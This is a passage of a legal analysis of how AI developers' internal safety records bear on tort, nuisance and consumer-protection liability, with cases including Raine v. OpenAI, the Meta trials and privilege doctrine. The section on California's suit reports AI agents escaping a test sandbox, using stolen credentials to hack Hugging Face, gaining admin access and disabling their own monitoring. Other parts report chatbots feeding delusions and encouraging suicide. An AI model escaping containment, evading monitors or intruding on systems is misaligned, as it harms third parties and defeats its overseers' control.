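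In Viscusi's experiment, almost 500 people eligible for jury service each read about a car accident. In some versions, the company had done no risk analysis. In others, it had analysed the risk and decided against a safety improvement, and the quality and details of the analysis varied. Participants awarded punitive damages more often when the company had done an analysis. Even a sound analysis that followed government agencies' methods did not make punitive damages less likely.

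Participants awarded more when the company had placed a higher value on a life. Viscusi attributes this to anchoring, in which people choose an amount by starting from a figure they have seen. The effect penalises more cautious companies, because a higher value makes more safety improvements look worthwhile. In Ford's rollover calculation, for example, the benefits of the $11 change would have matched or exceeded its cost if Ford had valued a life at about $690,000 or more instead of $200,000.

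Viscusi (2002) again found that mock jurors punished companies for balancing risk against cost, but the amounts varied with how the economic analysis was presented. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi found that state judges made fewer mistakes about risk than mock jurors did. This is some reassurance for companies, since judges can reduce an award.

Real verdicts are hard to predict from these results. The participants read a short description and answered a survey. They did not hear an engineer cross-examined or an explanation of why the company had made its choice, and they did not have to agree on a verdict with other jurors. A real plaintiff's lawyer would also attack a company that had never studied the danger, which could narrow the gap between the two kinds of company. Because most claims settle, the cases that reach a jury are not typical.

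Deliberation would not necessarily make jurors more lenient. A 2002 book by Viscusi and four other researchers collected about twenty experiments on punitive damages. Feigenson's *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* says the book reported that group discussion made awards both larger and more variable. Exxon partly funded this work, and the Supreme Court gave that as its reason for not relying on the research in its 2008 decision on the company's Alaskan oil spill. Lempert's *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards* criticises a related study by Viscusi and the psychologist Reid Hastie and rejects it as a basis for changing the jury's role.

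The experiment also applies less broadly to AI developers than it might seem, because Viscusi's hypothetical company analysed a danger and then left the product as it was. It therefore resembles Developer B more than Developer A. The results do not show how jurors would treat a company that found a danger and removed three-quarters of it.

### The Meta trials

In the spring of 2026, juries in Los Angeles and New Mexico decided against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, within a single week. Both juries had seen a large volume of the company's emails, presentations, survey results and research findings, according to Eberly in *Meta's Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure*. Meta's researchers had spent years studying how its products affected people, including teenagers' harmful experiences on Instagram and changes in emotional well-being linked to using Facebook. Some of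 this research was already public because Frances Haugen, a former employee, had leaked internal documents in 2021.

The Los Angeles plaintiff was a young woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. Two other defendants, Snap and TikTok, settled before the trial. The jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, liable for harming her mental health and awarded her $6 million (Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). According to the Associated Press's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), jurors determined that Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, and Meta appealed in July.

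New Mexico's attorney general brought the other case on behalf of the state. The jury found that Meta had hidden the full extent of the harm its apps did to young people's mental health, and returned a verdict of $375 million. On 6 August the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and take measures to protect its youngest users, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*. Moon (2026) reported in *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million in New Mexico* that the judge had ruled Meta a public nuisance and that the additional money will help fund state programmes. Meta made a profit of about $60 billion in 2025, and investors seemed unconcerned, according to Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). The two sums total $942 million, which is less than six days of that profit.

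A separate New Mexico case about privacy cost Meta far more. In September a jury found that the company had wilfully lied 26 times about matters including data privacy, hate speech and misinformation (Law360, *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*). The following month a judge ordered it to pay $25 billion, about five months of its 2025 profit (Associated Press, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, 2026).

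Evidence of what the company knew served different purposes in the three cases. In Los Angeles, the plaintiff had to prove that the products had injured her. In the New Mexico cases, the difference between what Meta knew and what it told the public was central to the wrong. The amounts suggest that a company can face much greater liability for contradicting its own research in public than for the harm to any one user. They do not measure how much worse jurors think deception is than a dangerous design, because a state that sues over deception can usually seek a penalty for each violation, while an injured person mainly seeks compensation for one set of injuries.

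### Records that help the defence

The test for punitive damages in *Grimshaw* requires proof that a company knew of a danger and deliberately failed to avoid the harm, so a document that proves only knowledge is not enough. Developer A can dispute the claim of deliberate failure by pointing to its first filter. California now also requires clear and convincing evidence for punitive damages, a higher standard than the plaintiff in *Grimshaw* had to meet.

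Remington's record of investigating earlier accidents helped it in *Loitz v. Remington Arms* (1990). A shotgun barrel had exploded in the plaintiff's hands, and the company knew of dozens of earlier explosions, but it had investigated them and concluded that overloaded cartridges were to blame. The Illinois Supreme Court struck down a $1.6 million punitive award and left the compensation in place. Remington may have been wrong about the cause, but its investigation was evidence that it had not ignored the danger.

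A company can also use its records to defeat the claim that it was careless at all. Developer A's stronger filter would have prevented 2 more break-ins per 1,000 errands. At $500 of damage per break-in, it would have saved $1 per errand. If the filter also slowed the agent enough to cost users $3 per errand, a reasonable company might have released the agent without it. Viscusi argues that a sound analysis of this kind should rule out both punitive damages and negligence. To be persuasive, the analysis would have to count strangers' losses in full and weigh them against the benefit to users. The April 1971 report that hurt Ford emphasised the company's own savings.

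*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts treat the safety features built into an AI system as evidence of how much care its developer took. A plaintiff could then point to a missing safeguard, and a developer to one it had tested and installed.

Whether a record helps or harms a company depends heavily on how soon the company acted. Lederle, the drug company in *Feldman*, added a warning within months of the first complaints from doctors, whereas Ford's managers considered delaying tank protection for two years to save money. Developer A installed its first filter before release, which helps it. If it had the stronger filter working by May but had not installed it when the agent caused harm in June, the delay would be much harder to explain.

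Jurors will also want to know who overruled whom, and why. The record hurts Developer A because a vice president rejected a safety recommendation and gave no reason except the release date. The vice president is also senior enough for a court to treat the decision as the company's own when it considers punitive damages. Engineers often disagree about safety, and overruling one of them is not reckless in itself. The record would look much better for Developer A if the vice president's reply had explained that the stronger filter made the agent unreliable, and had limited the release to users who approved each connection to another computer.

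Finally, a plaintiff will compare the memo with what the company told the public. If Developer A's system card gave the rate of 3 break-ins per 1,000 errands, the stranger could use the card to prove that A knew of the danger, but would struggle to argue that A had hidden it. If the card had instead said that the agent never entered a computer without permission, the stranger could use the March memo to argue that A had lied.

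## Lawsuits against AI developers and the records they rely on

Many of the suits against OpenAI already contrast the company's public assurances with its test schedules, monitoring flags and staff warnings. The plaintiffs know about these records mostly from journalists, former employees and OpenAI's own publications. Most of what they say is still allegation, though OpenAI has admitted some of the facts. Judges have ruled on very little.

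### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August, pleading both strict liability and negligence.

The parents allege that OpenAI moved up the release of GPT-4o, the model their son used, to beat a Google launch, and that it cut months of planned safety evaluation to one week. Tech Justice Law repeats the allegation in a later suit on behalf of another user, Michael Lines, and quotes an unnamed employee: "We basically failed at the process." The employee had spoken to the Washington Post, and OpenAI told the newspaper in 2024 that it had not cut corners. A press quotation is enough to support an allegation, but at trial the plaintiffs would need the employee's testimony, or the schedules and messages from the weeks before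 the release.

Proof that the testing took one week would help show breach. To show causation, the parents use a later OpenAI system card. According to their complaint, GPT-4o scored perfectly on handling requests for self-harm instructions when OpenAI tested it with single prompts, but only 73.5 percent in longer conversations tested in August 2025. If so, a test with longer conversations might have revealed the problem in 2024. OpenAI could reply that nobody used that test in 2024, or that the score does not measure what went wrong in this case.

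OpenAI answered the complaint on 25 November 2025, citing its testing before release and its published scorecard as evidence of care. Developer A would make the same argument about its first filter. But a scorecard is evidence only about what the company measured, so a good result on single prompts is weak evidence of how the model behaved in a conversation that went on for months.

OpenAI also denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argues that the full chat history shows this, partly because Adam described having suicidal thoughts years before he used the chatbot. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that OpenAI counted more than 100 times when ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources or people he trusted. A jury could see these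 referrals as attempts to help, or as evidence that ChatGPT repeatedly detected the danger and continued the conversation.

The company's terms of use raise a similar problem. According to TechSpot, OpenAI blames the death partly on "misuse" and points out that its terms prohibit users from asking for advice about suicide. Under California product law, misuse helps a manufacturer only if the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. The rule against asking for such advice suggests that OpenAI expected some users to ask for it.

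The parents also rely on monitoring records. They allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence. These flags are good evidence of what OpenAI should have known, but it is less clear that they prove what it actually knew. The law generally attributes what employees learn at work to their employer, but courts have not settled whether a company knows about a score that no employee has read. Automatic flags would be even weaker support for punitive damages, since California requires fault at a senior level, so the allegation that Altman himself hurried the release is important to that part of the claim.

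Both sides want to use the chat transcripts, but they have disagreed about how much the public should see. OpenAI (2025) said in a statement about the case that it had filed the transcripts under seal and that the family had then chosen to keep only some of them sealed. OpenAI left the court to decide how much to make public.

OpenAI answered the complaint and disputed the facts instead of first asking a judge to reject the claims as legally insufficient. No ruling on the company's internal documents or on punitive damages in the case appears to have been reported yet. One judge may decide such questions for many similar suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel had filed a dozen earlier complaints against OpenAI in California state courts by October 2026, and that many of them are now in a single coordinated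 proceeding.

### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI doesn't dispute that the attack happened. It announced on 21 July that an agent had escaped from an isolated test environment and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to reach Hugging Face's servers. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* adds that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI claims to have learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

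The dispute is about what OpenAI knew beforehand. Bonta alleges that the company removes safeguards from models while it trains and tests them, knew that these models could behave destructively, and "ignored or missed signs" in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. If staff saw the signs and carried on, the state can prove actual knowledge, but if nobody looked at the logs, it has to argue that OpenAI should have known. The monitoring logs and staff messages from June and July would probably settle the question, and the state says OpenAI has not handed over enough.

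#### Claims that do not require an injured victim

Bonta's claims are for public nuisance and unfair competition, not ordinary negligence. A public nuisance is an unreasonable and substantial interference with a right the whole community shares. The state can ask the court to end it without proving damages to any particular person.

A company's knowledge of a hazard can still affect its liability. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeal court upheld nuisance liability against former lead-paint manufacturers because they had promoted the paint for use inside homes while knowing it was hazardous. That case concerned the advertising of a product, so a judge would have to extend its reasoning to cover a company's research, such as the testing during which OpenAI's agents escaped.

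Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state can challenge business practices that are unlawful, unfair or likely to deceive the public. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants the court to order changes at OpenAI and take any profits from the practices he calls risky. The law also allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), an appeal court upheld penalties of about $302 million, or $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations, against a pelvic mesh manufacturer that had hidden serious complications from doctors and patients. A company that makes a misleading safety claim to millions of people could therefore face a much larger penalty than the $1 million maximum under SB 53.

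Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. In a negligence case, OpenAI could argue, as Wal-Mart did, that a company's rules may be stricter than the law requires. That argument is much less useful against the deception claim. If OpenAI told the public that it tested models in secure environments under constant supervision, but it did not, the state can argue that the statement was misleading regardless of what ordinary care required.

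#### More than 80 losses of control

Bonta also reports that OpenAI "recently admitted" to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The public knows of this admission through the state's complaint, not a court finding. Its value as evidence depends on when the incidents happened. Incidents before July would support the allegation that the attack was foreseeable, while later ones would support the argument that the danger continues and the court should intervene.

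The number is also hard to interpret without the total number of tests. Eighty incidents in 1,000 test runs would be a rate of 8 percent, far worse than Developer B's 1.2 percent, while eighty in a million would be 0.008 percent, far better than Developer A's 0.3 percent after it added a filter. The incidents could also vary widely in severity. An agent that briefly reached a public website would be less dangerous than those that, according to Bonta, gained administrator access to critical OpenAI systems.

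OpenAI and others found several similar attacks by its agents after July, and the state now uses these findings against the company, along with OpenAI's own reports that agents inside the company had disabled their monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. In the same complaint, Bonta accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency. These positions are consistent if OpenAI published some incidents and withheld others, but they mean that the state can use both the company's disclosures and its omissions against it.

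#### The subpoena dispute

Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* reported that Bonta had already served an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information that he can make before filing a lawsuit. An ordinary injured person has no such power and usually has to sue and then wait for discovery to get documents.

According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026), Bonta accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation and refusing to describe all the incidents it knows about. He says it provided only a little public information, some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Those messages are unlikely to show what engineers told their managers before the attack. Now that he has sued, the state can also seek internal messages in discovery, and a judge can rule on any objection from OpenAI.

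OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would keep sharing information. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from the company's instructions or goals. A judge could decide that these measures make an order unnecessary, but they don't address the allegation about what OpenAI knew before July.

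Pusateri also objected that the suit seems to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. As a legal defence, this resembles the industry-custom argument that failed in *The T.J. Hooper*. The objection also helps establish that the danger was well known. OpenAI would have a stronger defence if it could show that it took better precautions than other companies, but that may be hard if it took the usual ones. According to CyberScoop, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them.

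### A suit built on the companies' own warnings

On 12 November 2026, four days before California's suit, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the developer of Grok. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* seeks a court order, not damages. It relies mainly on public evidence, including Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, the estimate by Anthropic's chief executive of a 25 percent chance that things go very badly, and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". It also lists recent incidents, including an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

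Bonta argues that OpenAI's public reassurances about safety were false, while the nonprofits argue that the companies' warnings are true and that it is unfair to the public for the companies to keep building systems they cannot control.

The warnings would make it difficult for any of the five companies to argue that catastrophic harm was unforeseeable. They are weaker evidence that a company handled a particular model carelessly. Developer A's memo identified a danger, a rate and a better filter, while an executive's estimate that AI might end badly includes none of these. The companies could also argue that they publish warnings partly so that governments and researchers can act on them. A judge would also have to decide what to order, and a court can more easily order a company to install a particular safeguard than order five companies to stop developing a technology.

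One of the quoted warnings was partly required by law. Two days before the suit, Anthropic wrote in an amended filing for its public share offering that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. US securities law requires companies to tell investors about material risks, and investors can sue over serious omissions. A company selling shares therefore cannot safely leave out such a danger, even though anyone suing over it will quote the disclosure.

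The nonprofits may first have to show that they lost money or property because of the companies' conduct, as the Unfair Competition Law requires of private plaintiffs. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time and resources to counter a threat to its mission, as long as it did not do so just to bring the lawsuit.

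### State suits over safety claims

The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Each filed in their own state's courts, but they share lawyers, and large parts of their complaints are identical. As Bernard and Hendrix explain, the states mainly allege that OpenAI advertised its products as safe, especially for children, when they were harmful. The alleged harms include encouraging suicide and violence, giving dangerous medical advice and feeding users' delusions. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

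To show what OpenAI knew, the states rely partly on whistleblowers and other insiders who said the company released one model after another without enough safety testing. The states also cite OpenAI's own admissions about the Hugging Face attack, and Iowa brings a separate claim over how OpenAI tests agents. Other allegations concern promises and labels that anyone could check, including an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research and the 12+ and 13+ age ratings for the ChatGPT app. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

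Florida had brought a similar case on 1 June. The complaint (Florida Attorney General, 2026) names Altman personally as a defendant and opens by disputing OpenAI's web page for parents. According to the University of Auckland's *Is OpenAI putting profit over public safety?* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI had warned in its documents since at least 2023 that its model could coach people to commit crimes, and that Altman overruled the safety staff.

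The first part of that allegation may be easy to prove. OpenAI acknowledged in its GPT-4 system card, published in March 2023, that an early version of the model could produce content useful for planning attacks. OpenAI could point out that the same card described safeguards it added before release. The allegation about Altman is more serious, but Florida would probably need internal messages or testimony from the staff involved to prove it.

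### When a developer had already flagged the user

In the Florida State University case, OpenAI argues that it could not have known of the attack in advance. That argument is harder to make about the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, because the company had already banned the shooter.

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge killed two relatives at home and six people at a school, and then committed suicide. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that OpenAI has admitted it banned the shooter's ChatGPT account before the attack because of worrying use, and that the shooter got around the ban with a second account. The company said after the attack that it had considered contacting the police when it banned the account in 2025, but had not found an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm.

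British Columbia, which filed its own suit in September, also alleges that staff flagged the conversations as dangerous and that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. If the province can prove that, the case will resemble Developer A's memo and the vice president's reply. OpenAI would first defend itself with its reasons for deciding that the risk was not imminent, so a written explanation from 2025 could be among its most valuable records.

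#### How detection can support a duty

American law generally does not require anyone to protect a stranger from a third person's crime, even one they foresee. The main exception applies when the defendant has a special relationship with the victim or the criminal. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient told a university therapist that he intended to kill a young woman. The campus police briefly detained him and then let him go. Nobody warned the woman, and he killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious threat to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person.

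Plaintiffs could compare chatbot developers to therapists, since developers receive similar confidences and can review them. OpenAI could reply that it doesn't treat its users, owes them no professional duties and has far more users than any therapist has patients. California's legislature has also limited therapists' duty to serious threats against reasonably identifiable victims. It is unclear whether the Tumbler Ridge conversations named a school or a person.

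A second argument is that OpenAI took on the task of protecting others when it started looking for violent users. Someone who takes on such a task can be liable for doing it carelessly, but usually only if the carelessness increased the danger or people relied on the protection. The families would struggle to show either, because banning an account does not obviously make its user more dangerous, and few people in Tumbler Ridge are likely to have relied on OpenAI's monitoring.

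Detection matters in both arguments because it makes the danger foreseeable and means the company could have done something specific. It does not prove that reasonable care required a call to the police. Suppose a developer flags 5,000 accounts a year for talk of violence, and five of those users later attack someone. Reporting every account would send the police to 4,995 people who attack no one. A careful company might therefore report only the most specific threats. The alleged staff recommendation is important because it would distinguish this user from the thousands of others.

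In another case, the *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026) asked a California court for an emergency order to prevent further harm. The order would require OpenAI to block a ChatGPT user whom the plaintiff considered dangerous, warn other potential victims named in his chats and preserve his complete chat logs. A developer that has received such a request would find it hard to claim later that it had not been told of the risk.

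#### Where the plaintiffs can get the records

Thirty new plaintiffs joined the Tumbler Ridge litigation in September, bringing the total to 37 claims (Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). That month OpenAI filed dozens of motions asking the federal court in California to dismiss the cases so that the plaintiffs could bring them in British Columbia.

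OpenAI argues that the cases involve British Columbia's police, schools, mental-health care and gun laws, and that courts there can more easily obtain local evidence. That is true of evidence about the shooter, but the records of what OpenAI's staff recommended, and why its leaders disagreed, are presumably at the company. In a US lawsuit, the plaintiffs could expect to question several employees under oath before trial, while in British Columbia they would normally question one company representative. Moving the cases there could make it harder to find out who knew what, even if OpenAI still had to hand over its documents.

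### What judges have decided

In December 2026, a federal judge rejected OpenAI's bid to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations confidential and ordered them released with most redactions removed, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). The records should help the plaintiffs show what OpenAI's reviewers could have read before the ban. The judge did not have to decide whether OpenAI owed the victims a duty or whether a jury may see the conversations.

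Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in 2025, allegedly after ChatGPT had fed his delusions. His family sued OpenAI in federal court on behalf of his estate, and there was a separate suit in state court over the deaths. On 13 April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg ruled that the state suit was not grounds for throwing out the federal one, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that he did so because the state case would not resolve all the claims. The ruling did not examine the merits of the federal case.

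The 2025 order against Character Technologies let product claims over a chatbot proceed. The judge declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. OpenAI now raises a free-speech defence in the Florida State University case. The widow of a man who died in the shooting has told the court that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). If OpenAI won on that defence, the court might never consider what the company's records show about care or knowledge.

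Judges have let some of these claims proceed and agreed that some of the records should be disclosed. None appears to have ruled on whether a week of testing was too short, whether a published scorecard is good evidence of care, or whether a company's public warnings can justify an order against it. Whether banning a user can create a duty to call the police is also undecided, and a Canadian court may be the first to rule on it if OpenAI's motions succeed.

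## Confidential findings, missing records and tests never run

A developer's internal findings can reach a jury only if the developer recorded them, kept the record and has no right to withhold it. A company that fears its own test results might therefore run the tests through its lawyers, delete the results or not test at all.

### Lawyer-client privilege

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients for the purpose of legal advice. *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) established how it works inside companies. Upjohn, a drug manufacturer, learned that a foreign subsidiary had made questionable payments to government officials. Its lawyers sent managers a questionnaire and interviewed employees, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) demanded the answers. A lower court had limited the privilege to senior people who could act on the lawyers' advice,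 partly because it feared a "zone of silence" over corporate affairs. The U.S. Supreme Court extended it to lower-level employees, who often have the information lawyers need. The Court thought the other side would lose little, because the privilege covers what an employee told the lawyer, not the underlying facts. The IRS could still question the employees, and had already interviewed about 25 of them.

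Suppose the engineer at Developer A had sent the March memo to the company's lawyers and asked whether A could legally release the agent. The stranger's lawyers could not obtain that message, but they could ask the engineer under oath how many machines the agent had broken into. They could also obtain the test logs, which the engineers had produced for their own purposes. They could not demand the lawyers' notes merely because the notes contained facts. McGuireWoods' *Upjohn's Potentially Ambiguous Statement Leads Another Litigant Astray* (2025) describes a former deputy sheriff who misread *Upjohn* as allowing this when she asked for the notes of a lawyer who had investigated her disability claim.

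Marking a document as a legal matter does not make it privileged. In a copyright case against Meta, an employee who was not a lawyer had changed an item's status to "LEGAL_REVIEW" in a log. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that Meta could not redact the text that followed, because it neither sought nor gave legal advice. An employee's discussion of a worrying result with a chatbot may not be privileged either. Favro, in *AI Governance*, reports that a federal court in New York refused to protect 31 documents that a criminal defendant had generated with Anthropic's Claude.

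### Testing under a lawyer's direction

Facts are harder to separate from advice when lawyers direct the testing. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the plaintiffs alleged that Workday's hiring software was biased and asked for the company's bias-testing data. Workday's lawyers direct those tests, and only people who need the data for legal advice can see it. On 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that the data was privileged. According to Favro, she distinguished *Upjohn* because the lawyers had selected the data, so handing it over might reveal their thinking.

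Developer A could copy Workday and have its lawyers commission the break-in test. *Mobley* would help A withhold the report and the data. But under *Upjohn*, an engineer who knows that the agent broke into 12 machines should still have to answer a question about that fact. *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, written by Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke before *Mobley*, takes this view even of facts that employees learned only from a privileged report. *Mobley* is also a single magistrate judge's discovery decision and does not bind other judges.

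This secrecy makes a test less useful. Eichen and colleagues advise companies to show the results to as few people as possible, but the engineers who could fix the agent need to know how it got into the machines. Eichen and colleagues suggest running two separate testing programmes, one directed by lawyers and the other for ordinary business purposes. A court accepted a similar division after a data breach at the retailer Target. But if the business programme found the break-ins, its report would still be open to discovery.

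A company that keeps a test secret cannot also use it as evidence of care, because courts do not let a party rely on part of a privileged communication and hide the rest. Eichen and colleagues warn that even a summary for regulators or the public can forfeit the privilege over related documents. *Your AI Prompts Aren't Thinking* (Cox, 2026) describes a case in which a party relied on AI tests in testimony and then had to hand over prompts that its lawyers had written for investigators and witnesses. A developer that cites its break-in test in a system card would therefore have trouble keeping the full report confidential.

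### Work prepared for litigation

A separate rule protects "work product", meaning documents that a party or its representatives prepare because they expect litigation. The Supreme Court created it in *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947), fearing that lawyers would otherwise stop writing things down. It is weaker than privilege because an opponent can get the documents by showing a substantial need for them and no reasonable way to get the equivalent elsewhere, although lawyers' opinions receive more protection. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), lawyers for a group of writers asked ChatGPT to summarise their clients' books. According to Akin's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit* (2026), the court let the lawyers withhold the results that did not help their case, because the prompts reflected their thinking. They had to disclose the prompts and outputs behind the results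 they cited.

The protection fails if the company would have produced much the same document without the prospect of a lawsuit. In March 2019 a hacker gained access to the bank Capital One's data on about 106 million people. The bank discovered the breach in July and hired a law firm, which engaged the security company Mandiant to investigate. But Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant for the same services. When customers sued and asked for Mandiant's report, a federal court ordered the bank to produce it. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm's Incident Response Report* (2020) explains that the bank had not shown that the report would have been substantially different if no lawsuit had been expected. Capital One had first paid Mandiant from a budget for "business critical" expenses, and it gave the report to regulators, its auditor and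 about 50 employees outside the legal department.

Experian, a credit-reporting company, had protected a similar Mandiant report from disclosure. Byte Back's *Breach Report in Capital One Litigation Not Privileged* (2020) notes that Experian had not given the full report to its incident response team. Capital One objected that the ruling would push companies to hire unfamiliar investigators or to stop arranging help in advance. The judge replied that companies could use separate teams or separate contracts.

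Frontier developers would find it even harder to protect routine pre-release tests from disclosure. They usually have no reason to expect a particular lawsuit at that stage, and a company that has promised in its safety framework to test for cyberattacks needs the results whether or not anyone sues. It would have a better claim to protect an investigation after an attack, provided its lawyers ran the investigation separately from the engineers' repairs.

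### Self-criticism and later repairs

Some companies have asked courts to protect candid reviews of their own mistakes from disclosure, even if no lawyer took part. This "self-critical analysis" privilege goes back to *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), in which a federal court in Washington withheld the minutes of hospital staff meetings from a malpractice plaintiff. The court thought doctors would not criticise one another's work if their words could be disclosed in a lawsuit.

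Courts have mostly been reluctant to apply the idea to ordinary safety reviews. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), an injured seaman wanted the minutes of his ship's safety committee, and a federal appeals court refused to treat them as privileged. It reasoned that companies have many reasons to review safety, including avoiding lawsuits, so the risk of disclosure would rarely stop them. Developer A could not safely rely on this privilege to protect its memo.

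Repairs get firmer protection under Federal Rule of Evidence 407. If a company takes a measure after an injury, and that measure would have made the injury less likely, the plaintiff cannot use it to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. If the agent ruined the stranger's computer in June and A installed its stronger filter in July, the stranger could not present the filter to a federal jury as proof that the agent was defective in June. The judge could still admit the evidence for another purpose, such as showing that the filter was feasible if A denied it. The rule also does not prevent the stranger from obtaining documents about the filter in discovery.

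Rule 407 encourages repairs more than it encourages the investigation that identifies them. In *Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell Helicopters* (1986), a federal appeals court held that a manufacturer's stress tests after a crash were not a repair, so the rule did not exclude them. The rule also covers only measures taken after the plaintiff's own injury. Someone harmed in August by an old version of the agent could therefore use the July filter as evidence, which matters for a company that updates its products constantly. California's version is narrower still, because the state's supreme court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that it does not apply to strict product liability claims.

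### Protected reports in hospitals and aviation

Congress has given hospitals and air-accident investigators protections that courts would not create on their own. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, hospitals can send confidential analyses of medical errors to organisations that specialise in patient safety. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air accidents and publishes its conclusions, but nobody may use its report in a lawsuit for damages.

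| Material | Protection | What a plaintiff can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Analyses a hospital prepares for a patient safety organisation | Privileged in most civil, criminal and administrative proceedings | Medical records, other records kept separately and witnesses' knowledge of what happened |
| The NTSB's report, including its finding of probable cause | Public, but not admissible in a suit for damages | Investigators' factual reports and testimony about facts, wreckage and maintenance records |
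| Cockpit voice recordings | Available only if a judge finds that a fair trial requires them | The parts of the transcript that the NTSB publishes |

Both statutes protect the analysis of an accident but leave most of the facts available. If Developer A had similar protection, it could withhold an engineer's explanation of why the agent broke into computers, but not the logs of the break-in. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), Florida's supreme court held that the 2005 act did not cover incident reports that state law required hospitals to keep. By the same reasoning, a similar privilege for AI might not cover the incident reports that SB 53 and the RAISE Act require. Neither law creates such a privilege, although there are proposals to protect AI developers' reports.

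### When a lawyer's advice loses its protection

Privilege does not cover a lawyer's advice that a client uses to commit or conceal a crime or fraud. Many courts apply this crime-fraud exception on probable cause alone, meaning reasonable grounds to believe the client used the advice this way.

The most relevant dispute for AI developers concerns Meta's research on teenagers. The District of Columbia sued Meta under its consumer protection law in 2023 (*District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc*). Meta handed over four documents during discovery, then tried to take them back as privileged. In October 2025, Judge Williams ordered the company to produce them. In the documents, written between November 2022 and July 2023, Meta researchers relayed advice from the company's lawyers. Two described advice to remove findings about teenagers' vulnerability because government investigators could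 use them. The third concerned efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health, and the fourth concerned a presentation to executives about harmful content.

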